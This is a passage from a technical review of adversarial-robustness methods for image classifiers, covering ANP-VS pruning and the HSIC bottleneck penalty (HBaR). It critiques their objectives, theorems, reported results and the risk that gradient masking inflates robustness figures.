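In the original method, the mask learns which units help to classify clean images. ANP-VS swaps the clean images for adversarial ones. For each batch, PGD attacks the network with its current weights and mask, and the likelihood then uses the attacked images $\tilde{x}_n$. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $M$ for the mask, training maximises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p\left(y_n \mid f(\tilde{x}_n;\, \theta \odot M)\right)\right] - D_{KL}\left[q(M,\pi)\,\|\,p(M,\pi)\right]$$

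The first term is higher when the network gives the correct label a high probability under attack, and the second penalises the network for the units it keeps. *Adversarial Neural Pruning* says to minimise this expression, which must be a slip, because doing so would train the mask to misclassify attacked images and to move as far from the sparse prior as possible. Lee and colleagues maximise the corresponding expression for clean images, and any practical implementation would minimise the negative of the adversarial version, which is the adversarial loss plus the KL term.

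The weights have a different objective. They minimise the adversarial loss plus the vulnerability suppression (VS) loss, which is the network's vulnerability $V$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta \odot M, \tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\, V\right]$$

Madaan and colleagues describe the method as learning a mask that prunes vulnerable features by minimising both the adversarial loss and the vulnerability suppression (VS) loss. In their equations, though, the VS loss trains only the weights, and the mask is trained on the adversarial loss and the KL term.

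In the earlier example, an attack moved unit A's output by 0.4 and unit B's by 0.1. Suppose that switching off A would lower the total log-likelihood on attacked training images by 500, and switching off B would lower it by 3. With a KL penalty of around 10 for each unit, the mask keeps A and drops B, although A is four times as vulnerable. A criterion that ranked units by vulnerability would drop A and keep B.

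The VS loss can still affect the mask indirectly. If the loss shrinks the outputs of a heavily distorted unit, the unit may become less useful, and the mask may then drop it. The mask in turn lowers vulnerability by switching units off, but vulnerability is not the pruning criterion.

The published commands set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 for CIFAR-10, 0.001 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-100. If $V$ were an average over units of about 0.05, as in the CIFAR-10 results, the penalty would be around 0.000005, which would barely affect the weights beside a classification loss on the order of 1. The code therefore probably calculates the VS loss by summing the distortions of the units in each layer instead of averaging them. The three values of $\lambda$ span a factor of 1,000, so it will probably need tuning for a new dataset.

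### The threshold for removing a unit

After training, Lee and colleagues delete every neuron or filter whose learned probability $\pi_k$ has an expected value below 0.001. They tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0001 and saw no significant difference, which suggests that few units end up near the cutoff.

*Adversarial Neural Pruning* gives the same threshold but applies it to the "drop probability". Read literally, this would remove the units that are on more than 99.9% of the time and keep the useless ones. Since $\pi_k$ is the probability that a unit stays, the rule should match the one Lee and colleagues give. Madaan and colleagues built their code on an existing Bayesian dropout library, so the mistake is almost certainly just in the wording.

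They also use adversarial examples to train masks with another Bayesian pruning method, the variational information bottleneck. It multiplies each unit's output by random Gaussian noise with a learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds a penalty of $\log(1+\mu^2/\sigma^2)$ for each unit. The method removes units whose ratio $\mu^2/\sigma^2$ is near zero, because their output is almost entirely noise. The adversarial version again trains on PGD examples. Training a mask on attacked images therefore doesn't require beta-Bernoulli dropout. This variant also doesn't rank units by vulnerability.

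### Reported results

Madaan and colleagues tested ANP-VS with a small LeNet network on MNIST and with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging each result over five runs. They attacked the networks with 40-step PGD, using a perturbation budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the two CIFAR datasets. Training on the CIFAR datasets used the same 0.03 budget, with 10 PGD steps per image for 200 epochs.

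They also ran a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a separate, adversarially trained network and feeds them to the network under test without using that network's gradients.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under transfer attack | Memory | Reduction in operations | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 99.14% | 88.03% | 94.18% | 100% | 1x | 0% |
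| MNIST | ANP-VS | 99.05% | 91.31% | 95.43% | 6.81% | 10.57x | 84.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.50% | 49.85% | 63.70% | 100% | 1x | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ANP-VS | 88.18% | 56.21% | 71.44% | 12.27% | 2.41x | 76.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 57.79% | 19.07% | 32.47% | 100% | 1x | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ANP-VS | 59.15% | 22.35% | 37.01% | 16.74% | 2.02x | 66.80% |

On CIFAR-10, ANP-VS beats plain adversarial training by 6.36 points under PGD and has slightly higher clean accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-100 the gain is 3.28 points. The margins are smaller against the strongest baseline on each dataset: 3.96 points on CIFAR-10 (adversarial training after pretraining), 1.64 on MNIST and 1.14 on CIFAR-100 (both TRADES).

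ANP-VS is reportedly more robust than the unpruned network while using a fraction of its resources, a stronger claim than most pruning papers make.

The number of operations falls by much less than the memory, though it is unclear what the memory figure measures. Madaan and colleagues define it as the space for the hidden feature maps, the intermediate images that the network computes. But they list the adversarially trained Bayesian network at 200%, which makes more sense for weights than for feature maps, since that network stores two numbers for each weight.

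The CIFAR-10 figures suggest the same thing. In a VGG-16, the last six convolutional layers account for about 88% of the weights, 39% of the operations and only 11% of the feature-map values. Cutting the feature maps to 12.27% would require removing most of the early channels, which would reduce operations by more than 2.41 times. Removing mainly late channels would produce the reported pattern of far fewer weights and modestly fewer operations. If the 12.27% refers to weights, the pruning rate is about 8x.

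The robust accuracy of ANP-VS declines only after it has removed about 80% of the network. This is expected of a criterion that first removes units the network can do without and eventually reaches units it needs to recognise attacked images.

### Where the gain comes from

Madaan and colleagues also tested the two parts of ANP-VS separately on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Gain over adversarial training |
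|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.85% | |
| With the VS loss only | 51.52% | 1.67 points |
| With the mask only | 55.63% | 5.78 points |
| With both (ANP-VS) | 56.21% | 6.36 points |

The mask alone provides about 90% of the gain. The VS loss adds only another 0.58 points, or 58 of the 10,000 test images, which could be within the normal variation between training runs.

The VS loss and the mask each roughly halve the network's vulnerability, but the mask improves robust accuracy more than three times as much, so reduced vulnerability can't fully explain the gains. The VS loss can lower measured vulnerability just by shrinking outputs, and the mask can do so just by zeroing units.

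Madaan and colleagues cite the ablation as evidence that suppressing distortion produces robustness. The ablation fits better with the view that the mask helps in some other way and that lower vulnerability is partly a side effect.

Regularisation could explain an improvement in robust accuracy of a few points. Switching units off at random during training makes it harder for a network to memorise its training data, and adversarial training is particularly prone to memorising. The same kind of mask also helps without attacks. Lee and colleagues reduced the error of a VGG network on clean CIFAR-100 images from 33.10% to 28.97% while using 2.46 times fewer operations. In tests by Madaan and colleagues, Bayesian pruning without adversarial training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.44% to 69.40%. If regularisation is the cause, the choice of units may matter less than the random switching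 during training.

Pretraining might explain another part of the gain. The published commands train an ordinary base network before running ANP-VS, and Lee and colleagues also pretrain their networks before sparsifying them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training after pretraining reached 52.25%, 2.40 points better than adversarial training alone. If the mask benefits from pretraining that the plain baseline lacked, the fair comparison for the mask alone is 55.63% against 52.25%, a gain of 3.38 points instead of 5.78.

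Madaan and colleagues compared ANP-VS with a baseline that first prunes the network using the ordinary Bayesian mask and then adversarially trains what remains. ANP-VS did better, so sparsity alone does not seem to explain its performance. A mask learned from attacked images appears to have some advantage over one learned from clean images.

But the baseline differs from ANP-VS in several ways, any of which might explain why it does worse. ANP-VS trains its mask on attacked images, together with the weights. The baseline fixes its mask before the weights have adapted to attacks, and it has no random switching during adversarial training.

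ANP-VS also beat the paper's ADMM baseline, an optimisation procedure that ends by removing the smallest weights, but this is a weak test of its criterion against magnitude pruning. The ADMM baseline removes individual weights instead of channels, and its accuracy on clean images is 78.15%, more than 9 points below adversarial training.

A better test would remove the smallest channels of an adversarially trained network until each layer has as many as ANP-VS kept, then train both networks further in the same way, including dropout. Madaan and colleagues did not report such a test, so their results show that the whole procedure works under their attack, but not that it picks better units than magnitude pruning.

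### How far to trust the robust accuracy

Bayesian methods alone do not make a network robust. The Bayesian mask without adversarial training reached 14.30% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.79% for an ordinary network. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion about Bayesian neural networks in general. They used fairly simple attacks to break networks trained with state-of-the-art approximations to the posterior. Networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that requires much more computation, were also highly vulnerable. They traced earlier claims of inherent robustness to conceptual and experimental errors.

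Randomness in the mask could make a network look more robust than it is. If the network draws a new mask each time it processes an image, PGD computes its gradient with one mask and the network classifies the result with another. Much of the attack's computation is then spent on perturbations that work only for masks no longer in use. An attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many random masks at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

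Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, measured how large this effect can be. They tested parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise with a learned strength to a network's weights or layer outputs during adversarial training. Their experiments used a ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, with a budget of 4/255:

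| Network | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 10 steps, gradient averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50.94% | |
| Noise on the weights | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise on the layer outputs | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, noise on the weights appeared to add almost 10 points. With averaged gradients, the noisy network was more than 6 points worse than the network without noise. Noise on the layer outputs, which is closer to a random mask, had the same problem.

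The defence had also passed a popular checklist of five warning signs for gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradient access beat attacks with it, an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero, random search finds adversarial examples, and a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Popovic and colleagues conclude that passing the checklist does not prove that a defence is sound.

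Whether this applies to ANP-VS depends on what the mask does at test time. Lee and colleagues replace the random mask entry with its expected value when they classify new images:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx p\left(y \mid f(x;\, \mathbb{E}_q[z] \odot \theta)\right)$$

A unit with an average probability of 0.9 is then always on, and its output is always multiplied by 0.9. This makes the network deterministic, so there is nothing to average over and ordinary PGD is a fair attack. If ANP-VS follows the same procedure, the problem Popovic and colleagues found doesn't arise. That seems likely, because ANP-VS takes its mask from Lee and colleagues, but the published instructions don't confirm it. The attack commands set the budget, step size and number of steps but have no setting for averaging over masks, which is a serious flaw if the mask is random.

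A random mask might still add little noise, because the KL term and the likelihood push most units towards being almost always off or on. The results of Lee and colleagues' tests were insensitive to the threshold, but this shows only that few units have probabilities close to 0.001. Many could still have probabilities around 0.5 or 0.9. Running the attack again with gradients averaged over 25 masks would be an easy way to check.

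Madaan and colleagues ran some checks for gradient masking. ANP-VS kept its advantage when PGD ran for 1,000 steps instead of 40, so the advantage did not come from stopping the attack too early. They also plotted the loss around test images and found a smoother surface for ANP-VS than for the baselines, which is evidence against masking because masked gradients often come with a jagged surface.

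These checks miss some failures. More steps don't help if the gradient is uninformative at every step, as it was for the overconfident network that Croce and Hein repaired by dividing its outputs. Such a network can also have a smooth loss surface, because its loss is close to zero and flat over a wide area. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 13.79% accuracy under PGD, which may be a sign of this problem.

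The transfer attack provides better evidence because it does not need the gradients of the network it attacks. If ANP-VS's robustness came mostly from masked gradients, the transferred examples should have fooled it at least as often as PGD did. Instead, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 71.44% under the transfer attack and 56.21% under PGD. ANP-VS also beat adversarial training by 7.74 points under the transfer attack, slightly more than under PGD.

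This gain may be biased in favour of ANP-VS. The attacker generates adversarial examples on an adversarially trained network, and such examples usually transfer best between networks with similar training and architecture. The adversarial training baseline is more similar to the attacker's network than a heavily pruned network is.

ANP-VS was developed before AutoAttack, a stronger test, became standard, and there seems to be no published AutoAttack result for it. Piras and colleagues do not include it among their 26 methods. They list one other Bayesian method, which treats the network's connections as random and samples which weights to keep during adversarial training. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack, but Piras and colleagues could not get the code to work in their benchmark.

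The benchmark's results for other methods give a rough idea of how accurate ANP-VS would be under AutoAttack. For pruned VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the PGD accuracy in the original papers was 2.3 to 5.5 points higher than the AutoAttack accuracy in the benchmark, although some of that difference may come from retraining the networks. Subtracting the same amount from 56.21% would leave ANP-VS with roughly 51% to 54%, but no VGG-16 in the benchmark, pruned or unpruned, exceeds 45.09%. The ANP-VS tests used a budget of 0.03, which is slightly easier than 8/255, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

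The same subtraction puts the adversarial training baseline of Madaan and colleagues at about 44% to 48%, close to the unpruned network in the benchmark. Their baseline therefore looks ordinary, while the ANP-VS result looks unusually good. Either the mask trains robust networks better than any of the later methods in the benchmark, or PGD overestimates the robustness of ANP-VS by more than it does for the others. The second explanation seems more likely, but the transfer results make it hard to dismiss the whole gain. Until someone runs AutoAttack on the network, with averaged gradients if the mask is random, the safest conclusion is that ANP-VS probably keeps most of the robustness of adversarial training and may add a little.

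### What ANP-VS saves

The reported reductions in computation apply only to the finished network. ANP-VS removes whole channels, so ordinary hardware benefits from these reductions directly. On CIFAR-10, classifying an image takes 2.41 times fewer operations.

Training takes at least as much compute as ordinary adversarial training because it still runs the PGD loop. The VS loss adds a forward pass to compute the outputs for the clean images. Units are removed only at the end, so the attack runs on the full-size network throughout. The published procedure also trains the base network beforehand.

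Because the weights adapt to the mask as it develops, ANP-VS doesn't need the separate fine-tuning stage that many pruning methods do. This reduces computation compared with other adversarial pruning methods, but shrinking an existing large robust network with ANP-VS still requires generating adversarial examples on every batch, which is the most computationally demanding part of the work.

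## The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion as a training penalty

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It needs only clean images, whereas ANP-VS has to attack the network on every batch to learn which units help under attack. In *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021) use HSIC as a training penalty that pushes hidden layers to keep little information about the image beyond what predicts the label. Their method, HBaR (HSIC bottleneck as regularizer), removes no units. On CIFAR it adds about half a point of robust accuracy to adversarial training. Its reported gains without adversarial training are much larger, but they were measured mostly with PGD and have shrunk in later tests.

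### The information bottleneck

A CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed, and its label takes up about 3.3. Most of the image is therefore irrelevant to the task, and an attacker can hide a perturbation in any irrelevant detail that the network responds to. The information bottleneck, an idea from the late 1990s, is to learn a representation $Z$ of the input $X$ that discards as much as possible while still predicting the label $Y$. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, write the objective as

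$$\min_Z\; -I(Z,Y) + \beta\, I(Z,X)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and $\beta$ controls the penalty for keeping information about the input.

Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network because it depends on the full probability distribution of a layer with hundreds of units, and each training batch has only a hundred or so images. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, it is usually infinite, even if the layer greatly shrinks its input.

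The variational information bottleneck (VIB), on which Madaan and colleagues based the second kind of mask they tried, avoids calculating mutual information directly by adding random noise and using an upper bound. HSIC needs neither because it can be calculated directly from a batch.

### Measuring dependence with kernels

HSIC measures whether images that resemble each other also produce similar outputs in a given layer. It uses a function called a kernel to score the similarity of two items. The linear kernel multiplies the items, or takes their dot product if they are vectors. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

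For a batch of $n$ images, let $K_X$ be the $n \times n$ table of similarities between images and $K_Z$ the same table for the layer's outputs. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(K_X H K_Z H\right), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the row and column averages, so a similarity that all pairs share has no effect. The trace then multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and sums the results. With a Gaussian kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. PwoA, the method in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022), uses the same estimator during pruning.

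Suppose a layer with three channels receives four scalar inputs, (2, 1, −1, −2), with labels (1, 1, −1, −1). Channel 1 copies the input, channel 2 equals the label, and channel 3 outputs (1, −1, 1, −1). With linear kernels, the first row of the input kernel matrix $K_X$ is (4, 2, −2, −4), and the first row of the label kernel matrix is (1, 1, −1, −1). Every row of both matrices has mean zero, so centering with $H$ changes nothing. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and summing the products gives 36. Dividing by $(4-1)^2 = 9$ gives an HSIC of 4 between the input and the label, and therefore between channel 1 and the label.

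| Channel | Outputs | HSIC with the input | HSIC with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, −1, −2) | 11.1 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 1.78 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.44 | 0 |

Channel 2 is the ideal bottleneck because it holds only the label. But channel 1 has the higher HSIC with the label because its values are larger. This scale problem also affects vulnerability. Using the squared correlation instead of HSIC corrects it, giving 0.9 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2.

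Channel 3 is stronger evidence that HSIC doesn't measure sensitivity. Its sign flips between every pair of neighbouring inputs, so a small perturbation changes it more easily than either of the other channels, yet its HSIC with the input is by far the lowest. HSIC is high when similar inputs give similar outputs, so a channel whose sign flips between neighbours scores low.

Linear kernels also miss nonlinear dependence. A channel that outputs $2|x|-3$, which gives (1, −1, −1, 1) here, has an HSIC of zero with the input, although the input determines it completely. A Gaussian kernel can detect this in principle. Wang and colleagues use Gaussian kernels for the images and the layers, and a linear kernel for the labels. But their Gaussian kernels are so wide, at $5\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ dimensions, that they behave much like linear ones. If every dimension has a variance of 1, a typical pair of items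 has a similarity of about $e^{-1/25}$, or 0.96.

### The HBaR penalty

HBaR adds two terms to the ordinary loss $L$ for each of the $M$ layers:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda_x \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_j)$$

The first sum pushes every layer to depend less on the image, and the second pushes it to depend more on the label. The constants $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ weight the two sums.

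Which channel has the lowest penalty depends on the ratio of $\lambda_y$ to $\lambda_x$. In the example, the useless channel 3 has the lowest penalty when the ratio is below 2, and the copy of the input does when it is above 3.2. Channel 2, which equals the label, has the lowest penalty only between these values. With squared correlations, channel 2 has the lowest penalty whenever the ratio is above 0.8.

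The HBaR experiments probably used a normalised HSIC of this kind. *H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include two of HBaR's inventors, lists HBaR among the methods that normalise HSIC to make it insensitive to scale. The published values also suggest normalisation. The entries of a Gaussian kernel table never exceed 1, so the plain estimator can hardly exceed 1 either, but Wang and colleagues report values as high as 56. Their values for HSIC with the label never exceed 9.00, the most that a normalised version could give for ten classes.

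The penalty takes little time to compute because it requires no attack and, with a batch of 128 images, needs one 128 × 128 similarity table per layer. An earlier method trained networks on HSIC alone, one layer at a time, and reached only 59.18% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. HBaR keeps the ordinary loss and trains all layers together, which gives 95.27%, compared with 95.32% for ordinary training.

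HBaR saves less training compute over adversarial training than skipping the PGD loop would suggest, because it trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the adversarially trained networks for 95. The finished network also takes as much compute to run as before.

HBaR can also be added to adversarial training. The HSIC terms still use the clean images, but the classification loss uses the attacked ones, so training still needs the PGD loop and its compute.

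### What the theorems establish

Two theorems are meant to explain why lowering HSIC with the input should make a network robust. Both cover a network $h_\theta$ with a single output number, as in a two-class problem. In the conference proceedings, Wang and colleagues state the first as

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) \ge \frac{b_X\, b_Z}{B_X\, B_Z}\, \sup_\theta \mathrm{Var}\left(h_\theta(X)\right)$$

$B_X$ and $B_Z$ limit the size of the output as a function of the image and of the layer, and $b_X$ and $b_Z$ limit the functions the two kernels can represent. The preprint misprints $B_Z$ as $b_X$ in the denominator, since the proof ends with $B_Z$.

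If HSIC with the input is small, the output barely varies from one image to another. This alone isn't enough for robustness, because a classifier still has to give different outputs for images of different classes. HBaR therefore also needs the label term.

The argument makes sense if the supremum (the largest value) over $\theta$ covers only the weights after layer $Z$, with the weights up to $Z$ held fixed. If it covered all possible weights, as written, the right-hand side would be a fixed positive number that no network's HSIC could fall below, but a layer that outputs a constant has an HSIC of zero.

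The proof also starts from a lemma that HSIC is at least as large as the covariance between any unit-size function of the input and any unit-size function of the layer. Channel 3 in the example contradicts this, because its covariance with the input is 2/3 but its HSIC is the square of that, 0.44. The lemma holds for the square root of HSIC, so both theorems should contain the square root, which makes their bounds weaker whenever HSIC is below 1.

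The second theorem is about attacks. It assumes that the input follows a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of its $d_X$ dimensions. For any perturbation $\delta$ with a budget of $r$ per input value,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|h_\theta(X+\delta) - h_\theta(X)\right| \le \frac{B_Z\, d_X}{b_X\, b_Z}\cdot\frac{r}{\sigma}\sqrt{-2\log o(1)}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(r)$$

Here $o(1)$ is any quantity that goes to zero with the budget, and $o(r)$ is an error that shrinks faster than the budget.

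The theorem covers only the limit as the perturbation budget $r$ goes to zero, and even there it gives little information. As $r$ shrinks, $-\log o(1)$ grows without limit, so the right-hand side eventually exceeds the left for any smooth network with positive HSIC, robust or not.

The proof contains a more concrete inequality, which cuts off input values beyond some distance $R$ from zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|h_\theta(X+\delta) - h_\theta(X)\right| \le \frac{B_Z\, d_X}{b_X\, b_Z}\cdot\frac{r R}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + \frac{2 r\, d_X B_X}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2} + o(r)$$

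For CIFAR-10, $d_X$ is 3,072. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a $\sigma$ of 0.25 (roughly the spread of colour values), a cutoff of $5\sigma$, and all four limits set to 1, the second term is about 0.001 and the factor in front of HSIC is about 1,900. An output between −1 and 1 can't change by more than 2, so the bound is informative only if HSIC is below about 0.001, or below about a millionth if the bound uses the square root of HSIC. A lower cutoff doesn't help much, because at $3\sigma$ the second term is 3.4, which already exceeds 2.

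The proof also has a gap, because it treats a bound on the average slope of the network's output as a bound on the average size of the slope. For the function $|x|$ with inputs centred on zero, the slope is −1 on one side and 1 on the other, so the average slope is zero even though a small perturbation changes the output everywhere. A jumpy feature like channel 3 also has slopes of opposite sign, so the proof misses the case that matters most for attacks.

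Images are not Gaussian either, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the theorem less general than they would like.

Miklautz and colleagues extend the bound from a single output to any number of classes, using a Gaussian distribution cut off at a fixed radius. They limit the perturbation's overall length instead of each value, and their bound grows with the number of units that the final layer uses. The bound also depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the hidden layers can magnify a change in the input. A small Lipschitz constant makes a network hard to attack whatever its HSIC, so it isn't clear how much the HSIC term adds.

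The theorems are best read as a motivation for the penalty. The case for HBaR has to come from experiments.

### Gains on top of adversarial training

Wang and colleagues added HBaR to three kinds of adversarial training: the standard PGD version, TRADES, and MART, which puts more weight on images that the network misclassifies. Each result is an average over five runs. The two architectures are ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, a wider and larger network. Accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 was:

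| Dataset and network | Training | Without HBaR | With HBaR | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.42% | 44.46% | 1.04 |
| | TRADES | 49.38% | 49.43% | 0.05 |
| | MART | 47.97% | 48.21% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD | 47.25% | 47.60% | 0.35 |
| | TRADES | 52.71% | 53.53% | 0.82 |
| | MART | 45.48% | 46.99% | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | PGD | 20.91% | 21.61% | 0.70 |
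| | TRADES | 26.91% | 27.46% | 0.55 |
| | MART | 25.09% | 25.21% | 0.12 |

HBaR improves all nine results, by 0.6 points on average. The standard deviations between runs are mostly between 0.05 and 0.2 points, so the gains of 0.05 and 0.12 could be due to chance, but most of the others are too large for that. The gains are bigger on MNIST, where HBaR raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training from 86.62% to 91.57%. Clean accuracy usually rises slightly as well, though on CIFAR-100 with PGD training it rises by almost 4 points.

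The first row probably overstates robustness. The network without HBaR had 43.42% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 41.17% under PGD with the CW loss, which is based on the gap between logits. A network's robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under the strongest attack, so AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples. Under the CW loss, HBaR improves accuracy by 0.63 points instead of 1.04.

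Whether HBaR helps at all also depends on the choice of $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$. For the WideResNet with TRADES on CIFAR-10, four combinations gave between 52.66% and 53.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.71% without HBaR. Using only the label term lowered accuracy to 51.50%, and using only the input term lowered it to 45.33%.

### Gains without adversarial training

HBaR's most striking result comes from training on clean images only. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 went from 8.57% to 34.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD, with no loss of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the loss to see which of them mattered, and measured HSIC at the last hidden layer:

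| Training loss | HSIC with the input | HSIC with the label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| Ordinary loss and input term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| Ordinary loss and label term | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| HSIC terms only | 44.37 | 8.72 | 19.30% | 8.58% |
| All three (HBaR) | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

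With only the input term, the layer outputs nothing useful and the network classifies at chance level. With only the label term, the network classifies well but is less robust than an ordinary one. The combination works much better than any part.

HSIC with the input is higher for the HBaR network than for the ordinary one (6.07 against 3.45). This conflicts with the simple explanation for HBaR, that a layer that depends less on the input passes on less of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher value to the label term, arguing that the network needs to balance low dependence on the input with enough dependence on the label. The ratio between the input and label values does not support this, because it is almost identical for the two networks (0.73 and 0.72). The measurements cover only the last hidden layer, so HBaR may have reduced dependence on the input in earlier layers.

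Varying $\lambda_x$ makes the balance explanation harder to accept. With $\lambda_y$ fixed at 0.05, the results were:

| $\lambda_x$ | HSIC with the input | HSIC with the label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 8.77 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 8.45 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 8.24 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
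| 0.008 | 4.44 | 8.21 | 95.13% | 8.43% |

Between 0.006 and 0.008, dependence on the input falls, dependence on the label hardly changes, and clean accuracy stays about the same. Accuracy under PGD falls from 34.85% to 8.43%, slightly below the ordinary network's, although the theory predicts that the network becomes more robust.

The results on MNIST are similar. HBaR does lower HSIC with the input there, from 45.29 to 15.68, but accuracy under PGD rises only from 0.00% to 8.33%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained with a weak input term and no label term had an HSIC of 3.22 and 99.13% clean accuracy, but no robustness.

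A narrow peak could come from variation between training runs, a real but fragile effect, or gradients that are misleading at some settings. The ordinary network's 8.57% is also suspicious, like the 13.79% in the ANP-VS tests, because PGD should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. If PGD failed on some images there, it could also have failed on the HBaR network.

Wang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at several budgets on networks trained without adversarial examples. HBaR beat the other information-bottleneck methods in almost all cases. They present these results only as a graph and describe the robustness gained from clean images alone as modest.

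### Gradient masking in bottleneck models

Korshunova and colleagues tested whether earlier claims for information-bottleneck models would hold under stronger attacks. They studied two methods that do not use HSIC. These were VIB, on MNIST, and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), a related method with a tighter bound on mutual information, on CIFAR-10. Earlier work had found that CEB networks could outperform adversarially trained ones under PGD without losing clean accuracy.

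On MNIST, the VIB networks were unusually accurate against a one-step attack with a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected from guessing. The gradients were evidently not leading the attack to the strongest examples. The group then ran 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.2, and accuracy eventually fell to zero as they added random starting points.

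On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks had higher accuracy under 20-step PGD than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 45.8%. A stronger set of attacks (two AutoAttack components and a third attack that targets several wrong classes in turn) reduced the robust accuracy of all the undefended networks to zero. A figure of 34.85% under 20-step PGD is therefore within the range that an undefended network can reach by masking its gradients.

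CEB did slightly better than no defence. The best network kept 15.8% accuracy under the strong attacks, but results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed. The loss was flat over large areas around test images, which explains why PGD worked poorly. The group could not tell whether bottleneck models are really more robust than undefended ones, and concluded that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence.

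They also built a toy problem in which the bottleneck should have worked. Each input had two features. The sign of the first always gave the label, and its values ranged up to 10, so changing the sign usually took a large perturbation. The second agreed with the label 90% of the time and only ranged up to 1. An ideal bottleneck would use only the first feature, but the trained VIB classifier also used the second, so an attacker could fool it by shifting that feature by 1. Training may therefore not find the best solution to the bottleneck objective, even when that solution is robust.

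This evidence applies to HBaR only indirectly. Unlike HBaR, VIB and CEB add random noise to a layer, which can interfere with an attack. But flat losses and overconfident outputs can occur in any network, and the undefended networks in these tests looked robust under PGD even though they had no noise either.

### Later tests of the HSIC penalty

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, tested nearly the same penalty on new networks. Their full method also switches off a few channels that have little dependence on the label, but they report results for the penalty alone. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255, they found:

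| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack (FGSM) | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 89.99% | 11.80% | 0.10% |
| VGG-16 | HSIC penalty | 92.03% | 43.49% | 12.39% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 92.19% | 5.22% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | HSIC penalty | 93.32% | 40.46% | 3.85% |

The ResNet-18 reached 3.85% accuracy under PGD, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 34.85% for the same architecture. The training recipes differ, so this isn't an exact replication, but a defence that depends this much on the training recipe is fragile.

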